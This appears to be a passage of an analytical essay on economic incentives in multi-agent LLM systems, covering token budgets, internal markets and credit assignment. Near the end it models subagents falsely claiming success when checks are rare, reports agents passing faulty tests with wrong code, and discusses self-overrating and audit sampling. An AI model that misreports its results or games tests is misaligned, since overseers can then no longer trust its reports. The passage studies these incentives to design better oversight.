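Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's research system, a team of agents, used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. If a subagent's reward depends only on the quality of its work, it has no incentive to save tokens, just as McKean's delivery department had no incentive to economize on trucks already in the yard. Developers can correct this by charging subagents for tokens. *RCR-Router* (2025), which decides how much each agent may read, trains on the quality of the result minus a price for each token and another for each unit of delay.

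The price of a token should be its shadow price, the gain from having one more token to spend. When many questions share a budget, *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) finds this price by trial and error. The system tries a price, works out how many tokens are worth spending on each question at that price, and raises the price if the total exceeds the budget. A team that shares several resources needs a price for each. *CLAUSE* (2025) learns separate prices for tokens, steps of work and the amount of data the agents retrieve.

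Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, used a shadow price to divide a budget among the four phases of a programming job: planning, splitting up the problem, writing the program and refining it. A language model first estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach half of its potential quality, and how many to reach 90 percent. From these estimates the system draws a curve for each phase,

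f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx)),

where x is the money spent on the phase, a is the most the phase can contribute, and b measures how quickly it gets there.

For example, suppose planning contributes 0.4(1 − e^(−x)) to quality and refining contributes 0.8(1 − e^(−x/2)), where x is the number of cents spent on that phase. If the two phases have 3 cents between them, the best division is 1 cent for planning and 2 for refining. A little more money would then add quality at the same rate in both phases, about 0.15 for each cent, and this rate is the shadow price. Similarly, the workshops that shared a press reached their best division when the last hour earned 5 in each. The system gives each phase a spending limit instead of the price, which avoids the problem that a correct price alone may not determine how much a unit should do.

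On 150 programming tasks with half its normal budget, the team kept 94.4 percent of its normal quality under the better version of this method and 88.1 percent when a language model divided the budget directly. The model gave about half the money to refining on easy and hard tasks alike, while the shadow price moved money toward refining on harder tasks. The two methods did about equally well on easy tasks.

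These figures leave out the cost of estimating the curves, which was about a third of the reduced budget. In a separate question-answering test, the advantage at half the normal budget was no longer statistically significant once this cost was deducted from the budget. A much simpler rule did almost as well on the programming tasks. It divided the money among the phases in the proportions they spend when they have no budget limit, which a developer can read from past records.

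Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's system works only if a model can predict roughly what additional computing will achieve. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested a similar ability by asking six models to predict their success and token use on 93 software tasks. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
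| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 75% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Only the two Claude models in the study predicted success better than a forecaster who knew just the average success rate. Some of the error may have arisen because the question given to the models did not describe the testing tools and several rounds of revision used to produce the actual results. All six models are also about a year old.

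Such errors are expensive when models have to bid for work. In a simulation, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each model's bid from its own predictions. A model that failed a task had to pay $2, so, ignoring token costs, a model that expects to succeed with probability p breaks even at a price of 2(1 − p)/p dollars. At GPT-5.2's average prediction, the break-even price is $1.16, but the simulated buyers would pay at most $1. GPT-5.2 won 5 percent of the tasks and earned less than 1 cent per task. It would have earned 38 cents per task if it had known exactly which tasks it could do. Gemini's overconfidence cost it less because it could do most of the tasks, and it earned 30 cents per task out of a possible 39. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave the models a summary of their past performance, the predictions improved but the average profit stayed at about 8 cents.

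These results seem to conflict with the success of the shadow price in Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's experiment, which also relied on a model's estimates. One likely reason for the difference is that dividing a budget depends mostly on how the phases compare with each other, while a bid depends on the actual level of costs and success. A model that underestimates everything would therefore distort bids more than budget shares.

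### Agents that buy and sell their work

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, replaced the orchestrator with a market. An agent buys an unfinished task from the agent before it, does some work on it and sells it to the next. The agent that finishes the task collects the final reward. If later agents pay more for well-prepared tasks because these are easier to work on, part of the final reward passes back to the agents that did the early work. The language models did not change during the experiment. Each agent had a small separate network that learned from that agent's profits how much to bid.

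In a test with simulated translators, a completed task earned $1. When only one agent could do each step, the sole possible buyer learned to bid almost nothing, so the agent before it could not recover its costs and dropped out, and the chain collapsed. This is the reverse of the double markup in transfer pricing, where a sole supplier charged too much. With four competing agents at each step, whose costs differed slightly, the market worked under all four bidding methods tested. With two agents per step, it worked under only two of the methods.

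Gemp and colleagues then built a market in which agents searched four separate collections of documents and another agent wrote the answer. The market answered 73 percent of questions correctly, for 0.10 cents each. A single agent with the same small model answered 48 percent for 0.035 cents, and one with a much larger model answered 79 percent for 1.06 cents. But the bidders had trained on the task, while the single agents only followed a prompt, so training may explain as much of the gain as the market does. With a different learning method, the market answered only 40 percent correctly.

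The market also had a central model that acted somewhat like a headquarters, reading the task before each auction and scoring how relevant each agent was. This scoring accounted for about half of the market's cost. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the market and a single agent with the same model both answered 85 percent correctly, but the market cost about eight times as much, including the central model.

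### Do copies of one model have interests of their own?

Companies use many of their remedies because managers want promotions, large budgets and easy targets. Copies of one model have no careers and own nothing, so one could argue that only problems of information and computing remain. Economists study such cases in the theory of teams. An early statement of the theory is Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). Radner (2018) defines a team as decision makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, examined a case close to that of an orchestrator, in which a manager with full information allocates resources to many processes, each with its own manager who knows only local facts.

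Members of a team share a goal, so they need no incentive to be honest, but communication still takes work. Suppose a subagent finds a fact that has a one in ten chance of saving another subagent 50 units of work. Passing it on saves 5 units on average, so the subagent should send the message if sending and reading it takes 3 units, but not if it takes 8. A good team therefore leaves some information unshared and occasionally wastes work as a result.

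Wolpert and Tumer (1999) argued in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that designers of artificial agents don't need auctions or other devices for getting honest answers, because they choose the agents' whole "psychology". A regulator, by contrast, has to work around the goals that people already have.

Some failures of subagents look like pure team problems. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a programming session in which an orchestrator ran four subagents. Two of them separately learned the same part of the program because the orchestrator had divided the work by task rather than by the knowledge it required. Another ran a command that affected all the shared files while other subagents were still writing to them, which could have disrupted their work. In a later session, Garg found that subagents did not automatically receive the main agent's special instructions.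 None of these problems required a conflict of interest. Kim and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since their teams shared one objective and still often did worse than a single agent.

The opposite view is that training agents on local rewards recreates the incentives of company divisions. Gemp and colleagues' market is the clearest evidence. Unlike division managers, the bidders had no careers, but the designers rewarded them for profit, and sole buyers learned to keep almost all of the value. The beer game gave a weaker hint of the same effect. Training a separate model on each position's own costs made the supply chain perform worse than no training.

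A reward can also make an agent avoid risk as a manager who fears failure does. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simulation, a success earned at most $1 and a failure cost $2, so a model should refuse any task on which its chance of success is below two in three. That is sensible if a failure costs the user $2, but if it costs less, the penalty makes the model turn down risks worth taking, as the division heads did at the print company.

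False reports of success could arise in the same way. Suppose a subagent earns 1 when the orchestrator accepts its report of success, and 0 when it admits failure. The orchestrator checks a fraction q of the reports and imposes a penalty of c for a false one. A subagent that has failed can then expect

(1 − q) − qc

from claiming success. Lying pays unless the orchestrator checks at least 1/(1 + c) of the reports. With a penalty of 1 it has to check half of them, and with a penalty of 9 it has to check one in ten. If it never checks, training will favour claims of success whether or not they are true.

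There is little direct evidence that local rewards teach subagents to misreport. Gemp and colleagues measured bids and Li and colleagues measured correct answers, so neither experiment shows whether this happens. Li and colleagues also tested a method in which agents rate their own contribution and their partner's, and the ratings adjust the reward. A high rating adds to an agent's reward when the answer is correct and reduces it when the answer is wrong, so an agent that expects to be right more than half the time gains by overrating itself. Li and colleagues kept the adjustment small compared with the reward for a correct answer. Vaid's agents come closer to false reporting, because many submitted code that passed a faulty test but gave a wrong answer. But one sentence in the instructions greatly increased cheating in that study without any new training.

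Two copies of one model can therefore behave like teammates if the whole team's result determines their rewards, or like rival divisions if each learns from its own profit. An instruction can also act as a local criterion. Subagents from different companies may have owners who want separate profits, which Epoch AI mentions as a possible longer-run complication.

### When headquarters can read, copy and rerun its subagents

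A company's headquarters sees what its divisions choose to report, whereas a developer can usually keep a full record of what a subagent read, wrote and did. The developer can also copy the subagent or restore it to an earlier state. These abilities make several of the corporate remedies easier to apply.

In the earlier example, a project needed a budget of 85, 90 or 98, and headquarters did best to offer 90 because only the manager knew the true cost. If a subagent runs the project, headquarters can release 85, read the subagent's record when the money runs out, and add more only if the work requires it. Headquarters then spends only what the project needs, without setting a high hurdle rate or refusing good projects. Unlike a manager, the subagent also has no use for leftover money, unless its training has rewarded it for spending more.

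Headquarters can sometimes test copies of subagents instead of using the Groves scheme. To decide which of two subagents should get an expensive tool, it can let a copy of each try the tool on sample tasks and measure the results. It then doesn't need to ask the subagents what the tool is worth to them or give them an incentive to answer honestly.

Copying agents could also improve internal markets. If two identical agents bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the winner pays what the work is worth to it, and that full value passes back to the agents that did the earlier steps. Gemp and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the winner makes no profit, so no independent owner would take part or copy its own agent. But a single organization that owns all the agents doesn't need each of them to make a profit.

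Copies of a model are much less useful for checking each other, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of ten copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their answers reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.8 independent answers. In the beer game, sampling a model up to 100 times for each order did not make its results more consistent.

Chen and colleagues can rerun a team's work with one message changed, which lets them measure a difference reward. A company could only guess at this reward because it cannot repeat last year without, for example, its sales department. The measurement is reliable only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, such as tool replies, the contents of memory and the choice of which agent acts. If a subagent has emailed a customer or changed an outside database, restoring its text does not undo the effect. Whoever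 runs the team then has to estimate the agent's contribution, as headquarters would for a division.

Reruns also require more computing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the computing needed to assign credit this way grows with the length of the record and the number of messages. In a chain of ten agents, trying four alternatives for each message and continuing each one four times takes 160 partial runs. This may be reasonable in training, where the lessons apply to many later tasks, but it is hard to justify for a single job.

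An orchestrator that reads everything its subagents read gives up much of the benefit of delegating. Twice, when Garg's orchestrator checked on its subagents, it received a complete transcript of tens of thousands of tokens. The text stayed in its working memory for the rest of the session, taking attention away from everything else. The orchestrator judged that this was more wasteful than the subagents' duplicated work, but Garg had no measurements to confirm this. An orchestrator can instead read a few records chosen at random, which is often enough to make false reports unprofitable, or have a separate agent read the records and pass on only what matters.

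None of these powers helps headquarters decide what to reward. Chen and colleagues describe their credits as exact for the team's final reward. In their experiments a computer could check every answer, but most business tasks have no such check. If headquarters had rewarded Shen and colleagues' consulting teams for business value alone, the agents that proposed the predatory loans would have scored highly under an accurate difference reward.
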